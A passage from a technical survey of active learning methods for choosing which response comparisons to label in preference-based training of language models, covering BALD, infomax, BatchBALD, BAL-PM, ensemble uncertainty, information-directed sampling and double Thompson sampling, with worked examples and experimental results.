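where V sums the same products over past queries. Lin bounds the error in a predicted reward difference by a multiple of the resulting width plus a small constant. The proof holds for very wide, fully connected networks, and one step of it remains unproved for transformers, the architecture of current language models.

The matrix V would have a row and column for every parameter, so it would be far too large to store. Lin therefore takes gradients only for a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter, and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Using fewer numbers gave worse results, and using more did not improve them. Lin also scales every gradient to unit length, because the raw length depends on how long the response is and would bias the selection. The scaling helped on a question-answering dataset but made little difference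 on summaries, which vary less in length.

In each round of the experiments, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 random prompts, giving 3,000 pairs. The rule picked 50 of them, updating V after each pick to avoid near-duplicates, and DPO then trained the model on the new labels. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels and scored the final responses. The gradient rule generally achieved higher rewards than random sampling on both datasets with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, although the rules ended with similar rewards on summaries with Llama-2. Muldrew and colleagues' rule did worse than random sampling with Llama-2.

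The width rule of Das and colleagues gave inconsistent results, but comparing it with the gradient rule does not isolate the effect of width. Lin followed their original procedure, which does not generate new responses as the model improves, so the gradient rule also had the benefit of on-policy data. The comparison with random sampling avoids this problem because both methods used the same pipeline.

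A separate experiment supports using the model being trained to select comparisons. Lin fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two sets of examples and then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other. A selection rule based on a fixed external model cannot adapt to such differences.

The gradient rule also ignores the size of the predicted difference, the weakness that Zhao and Jun identified. Choosing 50 comparisons with it requires a forward and a backward pass for each of 3,000 responses, or 60 gradients per label, while random sampling requires none. The extra computation may be worthwhile when experts supply the labels. However, Lin notes that selection rules tend to perform more alike on larger models and on very noisy data.

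## Choosing comparisons by expected information gain

Expected information gain measures how much a comparison's label should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward function. Entropy sampling ranks comparisons only by how unpredictable their labels are, and the width rule ranks them only by how uncertain their reward differences are. A comparison can rank highly under either rule and still teach the learner little.

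### Two ways to write the same quantity

Let H(θ) be the entropy of the learner's current belief about the weights θ, and let H(θ | ℓ) be its entropy after the learner sees the label ℓ. The label is unknown in advance, so the learner averages over both possible answers:

I(θ; ℓ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | ℓ)].

This is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is hard to compute in this form. With 4,950 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, the learner would have to compute 9,900 updated beliefs and estimate the entropy of each, which is difficult for a distribution over thousands of weights.

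Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both problems by using the symmetry of mutual information. The label reveals exactly as much about the weights as the weights reveal about the label, so

I(θ; ℓ) = h(E[p_θ]) − E[h(p_θ)],

where p_θ is the preference probability under weights θ and h(p) is the entropy, in bits, of a label with probability p. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the predictions. Both use only the current belief. Houlsby and colleagues call the rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because the score is high when plausible reward functions make confident predictions that contradict each other.

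Here are the scores, in bits, for the four comparisons in the running example, under a Gaussian belief with mean (2, 0) and covariance diag(0.1, 1).

| Comparison | Average prediction | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the predictions | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.473 | 0.359 | 0.114 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.886 | 0.766 | 0.120 |
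| D | 0.98 | 0.151 | 0.145 | 0.006 |

BALD picks C, and B scores almost as high. A has the least predictable label, but 0.993 bits of the label's entropy would remain even if the learner knew the weights exactly.

The second term also makes BALD discard comparisons that are merely noisy. When people are evenly split between a gold and a silver necklace, every plausible θ gives a probability of 0.5, both terms equal 1 bit, and the gain is zero. In the Welsh example, half of the plausible reward functions give 0.95 and half give 0.05. The average prediction is again 0.5, but each function's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

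Houlsby and colleagues compared entropy sampling and BALD on an artificial dataset that had a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Entropy sampling did poorly and BALD did well. On many real datasets the two rules performed about equally, which suggests that those data contained little noise.

### Why a Gaussian belief leads back to the determinant

The entropy of a Gaussian belief with covariance Σ is ½ log det Σ plus a constant. If the learner observes numerical rewards with Gaussian noise, a query z multiplies det V by 1 + zᵀV⁻¹z whatever the answer turns out to be. The covariance is proportional to V⁻¹, so the information gain is

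½ log(1 + zᵀV⁻¹z).

The query with the highest information gain is therefore the one that increases the determinant most.

With preference labels, the belief is only approximately Gaussian. Replacing V with the Fisher information matrix F gives an approximate gain of ½ log(1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀF⁻¹z), which ranks comparisons in the same order as the Fisher-weighted determinant. In the example, the approximate gains in bits are 0.007 for A, 0.077 for B, 0.132 for C and 0.005 for D. The approximation is close for A but a third too low for B, because it uses a single probability of 95% for B's likelier outcome, while BALD averages over all plausible weights, some of which put that probability much closer to 50%.

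Houlsby and colleagues also apply BALD to Gaussian processes, which are beliefs over whole functions. The parameters are then infinite in number, so the first form of the mutual information is not even well defined, but the second still works. For comparisons, they place the belief on the reward difference between two items. They replace the logistic function with Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. If the difference has mean μ and variance s², the gain is approximately

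h(Φ(μ/√(s² + 1))) − C · exp(−μ²/(2(s² + C²))) / √(s² + C²),

where C = √(π ln 2 / 2) ≈ 1.04. Scoring a pair therefore takes only two numbers.

Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with random sampling and other active rules on artificial data, eight classification datasets and three preference datasets derived from numerical ones. BALD was consistently among the best and improved substantially on random sampling. Its choices were sometimes poor at the start, when the model had little data to fit, so they suggest picking the first few points at random.

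### Infomax

Infomax replaces the difference of entropies with a variance. In the version of Dwaracherla and colleagues, the learner draws M plausible reward functions and computes the preference probability pₘ under each one. It then scores the pair by the sample variance

∑ₘ (pₘ − p̄)² / (M − 1),

where p̄ is the average of the pₘ. For each prompt, the learner needs M rewards for each of the 100 responses, after which scoring all 4,950 pairs takes only simple arithmetic.

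For a narrow belief, the variance of the choice probability is approximately (p(1 − p))² · zᵀF⁻¹z. This gives 0.040 for C, 0.005 for B, 0.0025 for A and 0.0001 for D, so infomax also picks C. The belief about B is too wide for this approximation to be accurate. Averaging over the full Gaussian gives a variance of about 0.019 for B and 0.034 for C.

When the plausible functions disagree only slightly, the information gain in nats is roughly the variance divided by 2p̄(1 − p̄). Infomax omits this division, so it favours comparisons with p̄ near 1/2 more strongly than BALD does. In the example, BALD gives B and C almost equal scores, while infomax scores C nearly twice as high as B.

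Both rules count any information about the reward function, whether or not it is useful. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax can use queries to refine the reward estimate for a response that earlier labels have already shown to be poor. In their experiments, it performed worse than double Thompson sampling.

### The robot that asked about identical options

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robotics system that learns how a person wants a car to drive by showing them two trajectories and asking which is better. The system synthesises these trajectories instead of choosing them from a list.

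The system gives every possible reward function a weight. After each answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that answer under the corresponding function. The total weight lost is the "volume removed", and the system asks the question that it expects to remove the most. In driving simulations, the system learned faster than methods that chose questions passively or did not synthesise them.

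If the average probability that the first option wins is p̄, the expected volume removed is

p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄).

The rule therefore uses only the average prediction and ranks pairs in the same order as the first term of BALD. The score is highest when p̄ = 0.5, which is true of any pair of identical options. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that such a pair is a global optimum even though the answer reveals nothing. They argue that volume removal worked in practice because the optimisation software usually got stuck at other, more informative questions.

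Even when the options differ, the question can be too hard to answer. Suppose a robot knows only that a person's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1 would be ideal if people answered perfectly, because it splits the possibilities in half, but almost nobody could tell the two speeds apart.

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with information gain. They interpret BALD's first term as the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer and its second as the person's own uncertainty when answering. A good question has a high first term and a low second one. A pair of identical options has zero information gain, the lowest possible score. Computing information gain takes about as long as computing volume removal.

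In four simulated tasks, each with 100 randomly generated reward functions, information gain learned faster than volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues then had 15 participants judge a driving and a ball-tossing simulation, and 12 judge a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method produced them. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour produced by the information-gain rewards. The study compared information gain only with volume removal, so it does not show how many questions either method saves over random sampling.

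### Counting the cost of a question

Information gain has a natural stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty c from the gain of each question, and the learner stops when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. They prove that stopping is then optimal, because information gain is submodular and later questions cannot be expected to add more than the best one available now. To set the penalty, someone has to decide how much information justifies asking a question.

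In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) divide the expected information from a question by the time it takes to answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, while a ranking of several items can carry more. They measured how long people took to answer questions about the sentiment of words, then simulated annotators to see how many questions a learner needed to reach 75% accuracy.

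| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick and label the strongest of four words | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank and label four words | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking needed the fewest answers, but picking one of four took slightly less time in total. Chatbot responses take much longer to read than single words, so a different format could be best for them.

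### Near-duplicates in a batch

BALD scores one comparison at a time. Retraining a large model after every label is impractical, so developers usually send the highest-scoring comparisons to annotators in batches. In robotics, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning* (2018) uses batches to shorten the time spent generating questions.

Adding up the scores in a batch can overstate how much information the batch provides. Suppose the pool contains ten near-copies of the Welsh comparison. Each has a gain of 0.71 bits, so BALD would give the ten a total score of 7.1 bits. But the belief contains only two equally likely possibilities, so the whole batch can provide at most 1 bit.

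Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the batch as a whole:

I(θ; ℓ₁, …, ℓ_b) = H(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_b) − ∑ᵢ E[h(p_θ,ᵢ)].

The first term is the joint entropy of all b labels, which counts overlapping information only once. The algorithm starts with the best single example and repeatedly adds the one that raises the joint score most. The score is submodular, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection also applies.

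Kirsch and colleagues tested BatchBALD on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with batches of ten. When the training set contained three slightly different copies of every image, BALD did worse than random sampling, but BatchBALD still did well. On the ordinary dataset, BatchBALD reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 for BALD. In Shen and colleagues' benchmark on language-model preferences, however, BatchBALD did worse than the Fisher determinant.

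The joint entropy is difficult to compute for large batches because each added comparison doubles the number of possible combinations of answers, which reaches 1,024 for ten comparisons. Kirsch and colleagues calculate the entropy exactly for about the first four examples and then estimate it from 10,000 samples. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) proposes an approximation for larger batches that requires less computation. The determinant avoids this problem because the joint information has a simple formula when the belief is Gaussian.

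### Adding variety among the prompts

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, handle redundancy by rewarding variety among the prompts. Their method, BAL-PM, selects the comparison with the highest value of

BALD score + β · (entropy of the selected prompts, including this one).

The first term comes from an ensemble of small networks that take a frozen language model's features as input. The second uses the same language model to represent each prompt as a point in space. Up to constants, a prompt x contributes

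log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d

to the entropy. D(x) is twice the distance from x to its 13th-nearest neighbour among all the prompts, n(x) is the number of selected prompts within that neighbourhood, and d is a setting. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. A prompt therefore scores highly if it lies in a sparse region where the learner has selected little.

Whenever the learner picks a prompt, the counts n(x) of its neighbours rise and their scores fall. Melo and colleagues set β to 0.01 and d to 1, so the first selected neighbour lowers a prompt's score by 0.01 and the second by 0.005. Updating the counts is quick, and the BALD scores stay fixed until annotators have labelled the whole batch.

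The experiments used human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. The pool held about 92,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 different prompts. The learner started with 320 random comparisons, then chose 320 more in each of 75 rounds and retrained its ensemble from scratch each time. Melo and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to held-out human labels. They used about 51,000 labels on other Reddit summaries and 2,284 on summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from training.

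BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same score on Reddit, and about 68% fewer on the news articles. Plain BALD was no better than random sampling on Reddit but helped on the news articles. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times in a single batch. Almost every BAL-PM batch contained 320 different prompts.

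Several further tests help explain the result:

- Removing either the BALD score or the prompt entropy made BAL-PM worse.
- Replacing the BALD score with the entropy of the label made it much worse. Melo and colleagues attribute this to label noise, since annotators in such datasets typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.
- Three methods that reduce redundancy by adding randomness to BALD's choices also did less well.
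- Language models with 70 and 140 billion parameters gave savings of 31% to 32% on Reddit, similar to the 7-billion-parameter model.

BAL-PM's savings may depend on the dataset. This one had more than six comparisons per prompt, so random sampling increasingly returned to prompts it had already used. BAL-PM might save less in a project that writes a new prompt for every comparison. Melo and colleagues also chose β and the other settings using a large set of labelled validation data, which a new project would have to buy. They did not train a policy on the selected labels.

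Prompt entropy can also favor nonsensical prompts if they are scattered widely through the feature space, because they then count as new even though they are useless. Melo and colleagues expect better language models to reduce this problem by grouping such prompts together.

### Where the belief comes from

All these rules need a distribution over reward functions, but ordinary training produces only a single reward function. The usual remedy is an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting weights or in the data they train on. Each model counts as one plausible reward function. Training several full language models takes a lot of compute, so in most methods the ensemble members share one model and differ only in a small part of it, such as the final layers or a low-rank adapter. Dropout, described earlier, can also produce several predictions from a single model.

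Ensemble members can become too similar. Two training techniques help to keep them apart:

1. The loss can penalise each member for moving away from its own random starting weights. The data then determine the predictions where there are labels, while the initial differences persist elsewhere.
2. Each member can include a randomised prior function, a fixed random network whose output is added to the trainable one. Training corrects for it near the labelled data but has no reason to do so far away.

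An epistemic neural network takes a random index as an extra input, and each value of the index gives a different reward function, r(x, y | index). An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which the index is the member's number. Dwaracherla and colleagues train such a network to minimize the average loss over random indices, with a penalty for moving away from the initial weights, which represent the belief before any labels arrive.

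Last-layer Bayesian methods keep a Gaussian belief over the weights of the final linear layer only. They use a Laplace approximation, which centers the Gaussian on the best-fitting weights and derives its covariance from the curvature of the loss there. The inverse covariance is the Fisher information matrix plus a multiple of the identity. The learner can update this belief without training an ensemble, but it assumes that the features are right.

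Any of these methods can give misleading results if the learner measures uncertainty separately for each response. If one ensemble member's rewards are all 5 higher than another's, the two members agree on every comparison, but the difference in their rewards still counts as uncertainty. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each member's rewards centred on zero to prevent this.

Related responses cause a similar problem. In comparison A, suppose the responses have features (0, 1) and (0, 0.8). Their reward intervals, at two standard deviations, are −2 to 2 and −1.6 to 1.6. Combining the extremes of these intervals gives a preference probability between 0.03 and 0.97. But most of the error is shared by both responses and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the correct interval is 0.40 to 0.60. Infomax and BALD avoid this mistake because they compute both rewards from the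 same sampled function.

### Whether the uncertainty predicts the errors

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles on the same Reddit data that Melo and colleagues later used. They fine-tuned each ensemble member as a complete language model of 417 million parameters, with a different final layer and a different half of the data. At each step, the learner drew 16 random comparisons and requested a label for one.

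After 4,096 labels, choosing the comparison with the largest variance across the ensemble was no better than choosing at random. Entropy sampling and a form of Thompson sampling did no better either.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with samples from a model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the true preference probabilities, so they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance rose from 0.25 with 3 members to at most 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated. Responses given a 70% chance of winning, for example, won about 70% of the time. A model can therefore be well calibrated even if its uncertainty estimates are a poor guide to which predictions are wrong.

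Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. Melo and colleagues add redundancy as another cause, but that seems less important here, since the learner chose from only 16 random comparisons at a time. The task also left little room for improvement, since a reward model of this size agreed with annotators only 62% of the time even when trained on all 92,858 labels.

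*RewardUQ*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four newer methods: ensembles of small final networks, ensembles of low-rank adapters, dropout with DPO, and a Bayesian last layer. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets, using Qwen 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on the RewardBench benchmark. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap.

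The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons. When they started from an ordinary pretrained model, they did worse than the methods that also adjust the language model. This is a drawback because active learning is most useful before anyone has collected so many labels, although a general reward model could still be a good starting point for a specialised task.

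The preference probabilities were reasonably calibrated for all four methods, and so were their upper and lower bounds. However, the test of the bounds is lenient because it penalises only intervals that are too narrow. A method that always gave bounds of 0 and 1 would get a perfect score but be useless for choosing comparisons. *RewardUQ* does not test whether methods with better scores select better comparisons.

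A later comparison, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), tests whether predictions with low uncertainty are more accurate than randomly chosen ones. On three preference datasets, dropout and ensembles generally passed this test, but their results varied with the dataset and error measure. Results also varied for conformal methods, which use held-out labels to set intervals that contain the observed value a chosen share of the time. These intervals help decide which predictions to trust, but they widen with label noise as well as epistemic uncertainty. A learner that requested labels where the intervals were widest could therefore waste labels on noisy comparisons, as entropy sampling does.

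## Information-directed sampling and Thompson sampling

A learner that maximises information about the reward function may collect labels for responses that nobody will use. Suppose a prompt has two good candidate responses, with estimated rewards of 4 and 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 each, and two poor ones, with estimated rewards of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 each. If the errors are independent, the predicted choice probability has a variance of about 0.067 when the two poor responses are compared and 0.022 when the two good ones are. Infomax therefore selects the poor pair for labelling, although each response in it has less than one chance in a thousand of being the best of the four.

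Information-directed sampling avoids this by counting only information about which action is best, and Thompson sampling does so by trying only actions that could be best.

### Regret per bit of information

Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, start from a bandit with numerical rewards. Let A* be the best action, which is uncertain because the rewards are. Each action a has an expected regret Δ(a) and an information gain g(a), the expected fall in the entropy of A* after the learner sees the result. If the learner picks actions at random with probabilities π, both quantities become averages, Δ(π) and g(π). Information-directed sampling uses the probabilities that minimise the information ratio,

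Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π),

which is the squared regret per unit of information about the best action.

The four actions of the bandit example, again with noise of variance 1, show how this differs from information about the weights.

| Action | Expected regret | Information about the weights (bits) | Information about the best action (bits) | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.23 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 1,200 |
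| B | 1.23 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 5.2 |
| C | 3.23 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 48 |
| D | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.001 | 43 |

The best action, A*, is almost certainly D (75%) or B (25%), and which one depends mainly on the second weight. Trying D refines the estimate of the first weight, so it gives a fair amount of information about θ but almost none about A*.

In this example, mixing actions gives a lower ratio than playing any single one. The ratio reaches its minimum of 3.1 when the learner plays B with probability 0.22 and D otherwise. Russo and Van Roy prove that some mixture of at most two actions always achieves the minimum, which makes the best mixture much easier to find.

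They use a smaller problem to show why the learner has to randomise. One action pays 1 half the time, and the learner knows this. The other pays 1 three quarters of the time with probability 0.2, and otherwise only a quarter of the time. A deterministic rule that looks only at the current belief would get stuck if it chose the familiar action, because the result would teach it nothing and the belief would never change. The expected regrets are 0.05 for the familiar action and 0.2 for the uncertain one. If the learner tries the uncertain action with probability q and gains g from each try, the ratio is

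(0.05 + 0.15q)² / (gq),

which is smallest at q = 1/3 whatever the value of g.

The knowledge gradient fails for the same reason. This rule values an observation by how much it immediately improves the learner's best choice. One success raises the uncertain action's expected reward only to 0.46, still below 0.5, so the rule assigns no value to trying that action. It loses 0.05 per round indefinitely, although several successes would have changed the decision.

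### From the ratio to a regret bound

A short argument turns a low information ratio into a guarantee. If the ratio never exceeds Ψ, the expected regret in round t is at most √(Ψgₜ). By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum over T rounds is at most √(ΨT) times the square root of the total information gained. The learner cannot gain more information about A* than it lacked at the start, so

expected regret ≤ √( Ψ · H(A*) · T ),

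where H(A*) is the initial entropy of the best action, in nats. The expectation averages over the prior, so this limits average regret and not the regret for the least favourable θ.

Ψ is smaller when one action reveals more about the others. For rewards within a range of 1, Russo and Van Roy show that Ψ is at most half the number of actions in general, at most 1/2 if every action reveals the rewards of all the others, and at most d/2 in a linear bandit with d features. The linear case gives a regret bound of √(½ d H(A*) T).

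With ten features, 10,000 rounds and 100 actions that are equally likely to be best, the bound is about 480. If the prior instead gives one action a 90% chance of being best and divides the rest evenly, the entropy falls from 4.6 nats to 0.8 and the bound falls to about 200. The bound for OFUL depends on the number of features and rounds but not on such prior knowledge.

These bounds give information-directed sampling and Thompson sampling the same guarantee. Russo and Van Roy derive them by bounding Thompson sampling's information ratio, which is at least as large as the minimum ratio that information-directed sampling attains. The evidence that information-directed sampling performs better comes instead from their simulations, where it had lower regret on three standard kinds of bandit, and from problems designed to expose the difference.

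### An action that is never best

One such problem has K ordinary actions, numbered 1 to K. One of them, action θ, gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. Each of the K actions is equally likely to be action θ. There is also an action 0, which gives a reward of 1/(2θ). Action 0 is never the best choice because its reward is at most 1/2, but its reward reveals θ exactly.

Thompson sampling never tries action 0, because it is not the best action under any plausible reward function. Upper-confidence-bound methods never try it either, because its reward is known not to exceed that of the best action. Both methods try the other actions one at a time until they find the best one. With K = 100, they fail about 50 times on average, and each failure adds 1 to the regret.

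Information-directed sampling plays action 0 first. This action has an expected regret of 0.97 and provides 6.6 bits of information, while an ordinary action has an expected regret of 0.99 and provides 0.08 bits. The learner knows the best action from the second round on, so its total regret is about 1 however large K is.

A second problem from Russo and Van Roy requires several informative actions in a row. One component is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, and the learner may divide its bet equally among any set of components. A bet on a single component has the same expected reward as a bet spread over half of them, but the spread bet eliminates half of the possibilities. With 1,024 components, information-directed sampling finds the valuable component in ten rounds. Thompson sampling always bets on a single component, because only such a bet can be optimal, and needs about 500 rounds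 on average.

It also matters that information-directed sampling counts only information about the best action, A*. Suppose a shop can show a customer any selection of n products, and the customer picks and rates their favourite of those shown. Showing all n is always best, so the shop doesn't need to learn the customer's preferences. Yet a learner that adds a large enough bonus for information about θ, here the customer's full ranking, will hide the favourite to find the second choice, then hide both to find the third. Information-directed sampling shows everything from the start, because A* is already known and so has zero entropy.

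### Learning for contexts still to come

With contexts, the best action changes from round to round, so the learner has to decide which best action to learn about. Hao and colleagues compare two answers. Conditional information-directed sampling treats the current context as the whole problem and seeks information only about the best action in it. The contextual version seeks information about the whole optimal policy π* and averages over the contexts likely to arrive:

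Ψ(π) = (average regret over contexts)² / (average information about π* over contexts).

The conditional version explains the failure in their example with a revealing action, which the learner never takes because the rewards it reveals matter only in another context. The conditional version can also explore too much. Suppose there are two equally likely contexts. The first has a single action, which reveals everything without regret. The second has k actions, including one that reveals the same information at a regret of about √(k/n), where n is the number of rounds. A learner that knows how often each context arrives waits for the first context, and its regret is of order √n. The conditional learner can keep taking the revealing action in the second context and incur regret of order √(nk), ten times as much with k = 100. No rule can tell these situations apart without an estimate of how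 often each context occurs. In RLHF, where the contexts are prompts, a developer could estimate this from a representative corpus.

The difference is largest in sparse problems, where only s of the d features affect the reward. Hao, Lattimore and Deng (2021), in *Information Directed Sampling for Sparse Linear Bandits*, first studied the version with a fixed list of actions. In a problem they construct, the most informative actions also have a large regret that the learner soon discovers. Optimistic methods then stop trying these actions, and their regret grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds, n. Explore-then-commit avoids this when rounds are few relative to features, but does worse than √(sdn) when rounds are plentiful. Information-directed sampling comes close to the best rate in both cases without requiring advance knowledge of which one applies.

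Only the contextual version keeps this advantage when there are contexts. Hao, Lattimore and Qin prove that the conditional version has regret of at least √(nds)/16 in one such problem. When the features allow good exploration and the best actions are themselves sparse, the contextual version has regret of at most about the smaller of √(nds) and sn^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. The second bound is smaller when d exceeds about s·n^(1/3), or 43 features for s = 2 and n = 10,000 rounds.

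The contextual learner takes much more computation than the conditional learner because it has to optimise a full mapping from contexts to actions in every round, while the conditional learner only needs probabilities for the current actions. Hao and colleagues approximate this mapping with a neural network trained to minimise the ratio on 20 sampled contexts per round. They tested it on one simulated problem with five actions and describe its regret as reasonably good, so the main support for using it is the proofs.

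### A version for human feedback

These methods observe rewards directly. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, extend the idea to preferences between whole trajectories of H steps. In each episode, their learner:

1. updates its belief about the environment, meaning both the rewards and the effects of actions
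2. chooses the policy π that maximises E[V(π)] + (λ/2) · I(π), where V is the total reward and I is the information that running π would give about the environment
3. runs this policy and a fixed baseline policy once each
4. asks which of the two trajectories is better.

This objective differs from Russo and Van Roy's in two ways. It adds information to reward instead of dividing squared regret by it, and it counts information about the environment instead of about the best policy. The shop example shows the danger of counting information about the environment. Qi and colleagues reduce this danger by replacing the environment with a simplified "surrogate". They group environments so that the best policy for one earns almost the same reward in any other in its group, and the learner seeks information only about the group. But two very different environments can share a best policy, and this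 learner will still give up reward to tell them apart.

Qi and colleagues bound the average regret of the chosen policy over T episodes by about H^(3/2)·√(T log K), where K is the number of groups. With S states and A actions, the bound becomes H²√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier information-directed method that observes rewards directly has a bound of H²·SA·√T, which is about 32 times as large with 100 states and 10 actions.

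For contextual dueling bandits, which have a single step, the bound with linear rewards is of order √(dT), apart from a term for the complexity of the reward functions. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) proves that regret can be as high as d√T/34. Both results can hold because this lower bound applies to a reward function chosen to be hard for a given T, while Qi and colleagues average over a fixed prior. Their bound also holds only once T is large enough, includes an extra constant of unspecified size, and assumes that the learner's belief eventually settles on the true environment.

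Another reason for caution is that the information term counts the numerical rewards along both trajectories, although the learner only sees which trajectory won. The proof limits the total of this information to log K, the most that anyone could learn about the group. That limit would follow if the learner kept the rewards as data. Because the learner never sees them, the proof can count the same information in many episodes, so the limit needs a further argument that the February 2025 version does not give.

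The surrogate is hard to compute, so Qi and colleagues also offer an approximation that avoids it. The learner averages all plausible environments and adds a bonus to the reward of each action in each state. The bonus is λ/2 times the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between a plausible environment and the average one, so it is large where the plausible environments disagree. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can then maximise the reward plus bonus. The leading term of the regret bound grows by a factor of only √2. The work is theoretical and does not test whether the bonus would reduce the number of labels needed for a language model.

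### Two draws for a duel

Thompson sampling is much easier to apply to large models, since it needs only draws from the belief. A duel needs two actions, and Wu and Liu (2016) choose them with two independent sets of draws in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*. The same K arms are available every round, and they keep a separate belief about each probability p(i, j) that arm i beats arm j.

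To choose the first arm, the learner draws a value for each of these probabilities and picks the arm that wins the most matchups under those values. To choose the second, it draws new values for each arm's probability of beating the first and picks the arm with the highest value. Both steps can pick the same arm. Wu and Liu want the learner to eventually compare the best arm with itself, but it must not get stuck comparing a worse arm with itself.

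Confidence bounds help keep the learner from repeatedly choosing the wrong arm. Suppose arm 1 beats every other arm 50.1% of the time, while arm 2 loses narrowly to arm 1 but always beats the rest. In most draws arm 2 wins more matchups, so the learner could keep choosing it first for a very long time. Wu and Liu therefore restrict the first choice to arms that could still win the most matchups according to their upper confidence bounds. They also exclude opponents that almost certainly beat the first arm, since the learner would gain little information from the comparison. Their regret bound is of order K² log T, which improves to K log T + K² log log T if one arm beats all others.

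Language models need a different version because each prompt brings new responses, so no pair has been compared before. Dwaracherla and colleagues draw a reward function from an ensemble and pick the response it scores highest, then draw again to pick the second response. Comparing a response with itself would produce a worthless label, so if both draws pick the same response, the learner repeats the second draw up to 30 times. If it still has no second response, it chooses a different one at random.

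In the example at the start of this section, the rule would almost always pair the two good responses. But like ordinary Thompson sampling, it ignores a response that cannot be best, even if a comparison with it would be informative.

### The first large savings on a language model

Dwaracherla and colleagues ran one of the first experiments to report large savings in labels from active selection with a language model. They drew pairs from 100 Gemini Nano responses per prompt and simulated the labels with a reward model built on Gemini Pro. The simulated labels were noisy, and two labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time on average.

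The learner trained only small networks on top of Gemini Nano's last layer, using ten of them as the ensemble. At test time, the simulator compared the learner's pick from 100 new responses with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano. Dwaracherla and colleagues averaged the results over five runs and compared four rules:

- passive selection, which takes two responses as the language model writes them
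- Boltzmann exploration, which favours responses with high predicted rewards but uses no estimate of uncertainty
- infomax
- double Thompson sampling.

Double Thompson sampling performed best overall. It needed about 3,000 labels to match what passive selection achieved with 30,000, and its advantage grew with the number of labels. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules that ignore uncertainty, but it also did much worse than double Thompson sampling.

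Tracking uncertainty helped on one prompt, where the simulator chose one of two responses 57.5% of the time. At some points in training, the double Thompson learner wrongly favoured the other response, but its confidence interval still included the right answer, so it kept testing and corrected itself. The Boltzmann learner had no confidence interval and ended with the wrong preference.

Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax fell behind because it kept collecting information that did not help find good responses. The test probably made this weakness matter more, because picking the best of 100 responses depends on ranking the top few correctly, and only about 10% of random pairs include any of the top five. Double Thompson sampling suits this test well because it concentrates its labels on the likely winners. It may suit other uses less well, and Melikidze and colleagues later got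 poor results with it in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

The comparison isolates the choice of pairs fairly well, because every rule chose from responses by the same fixed language model. For the same reason, it cannot show what happens when the policy learns from the labels.

### A policy that learns after every batch

Asghari and colleagues tested this on a larger scale two years later. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had not yet undergone RLHF, and used 200,000 different prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. The current policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. The labels again came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

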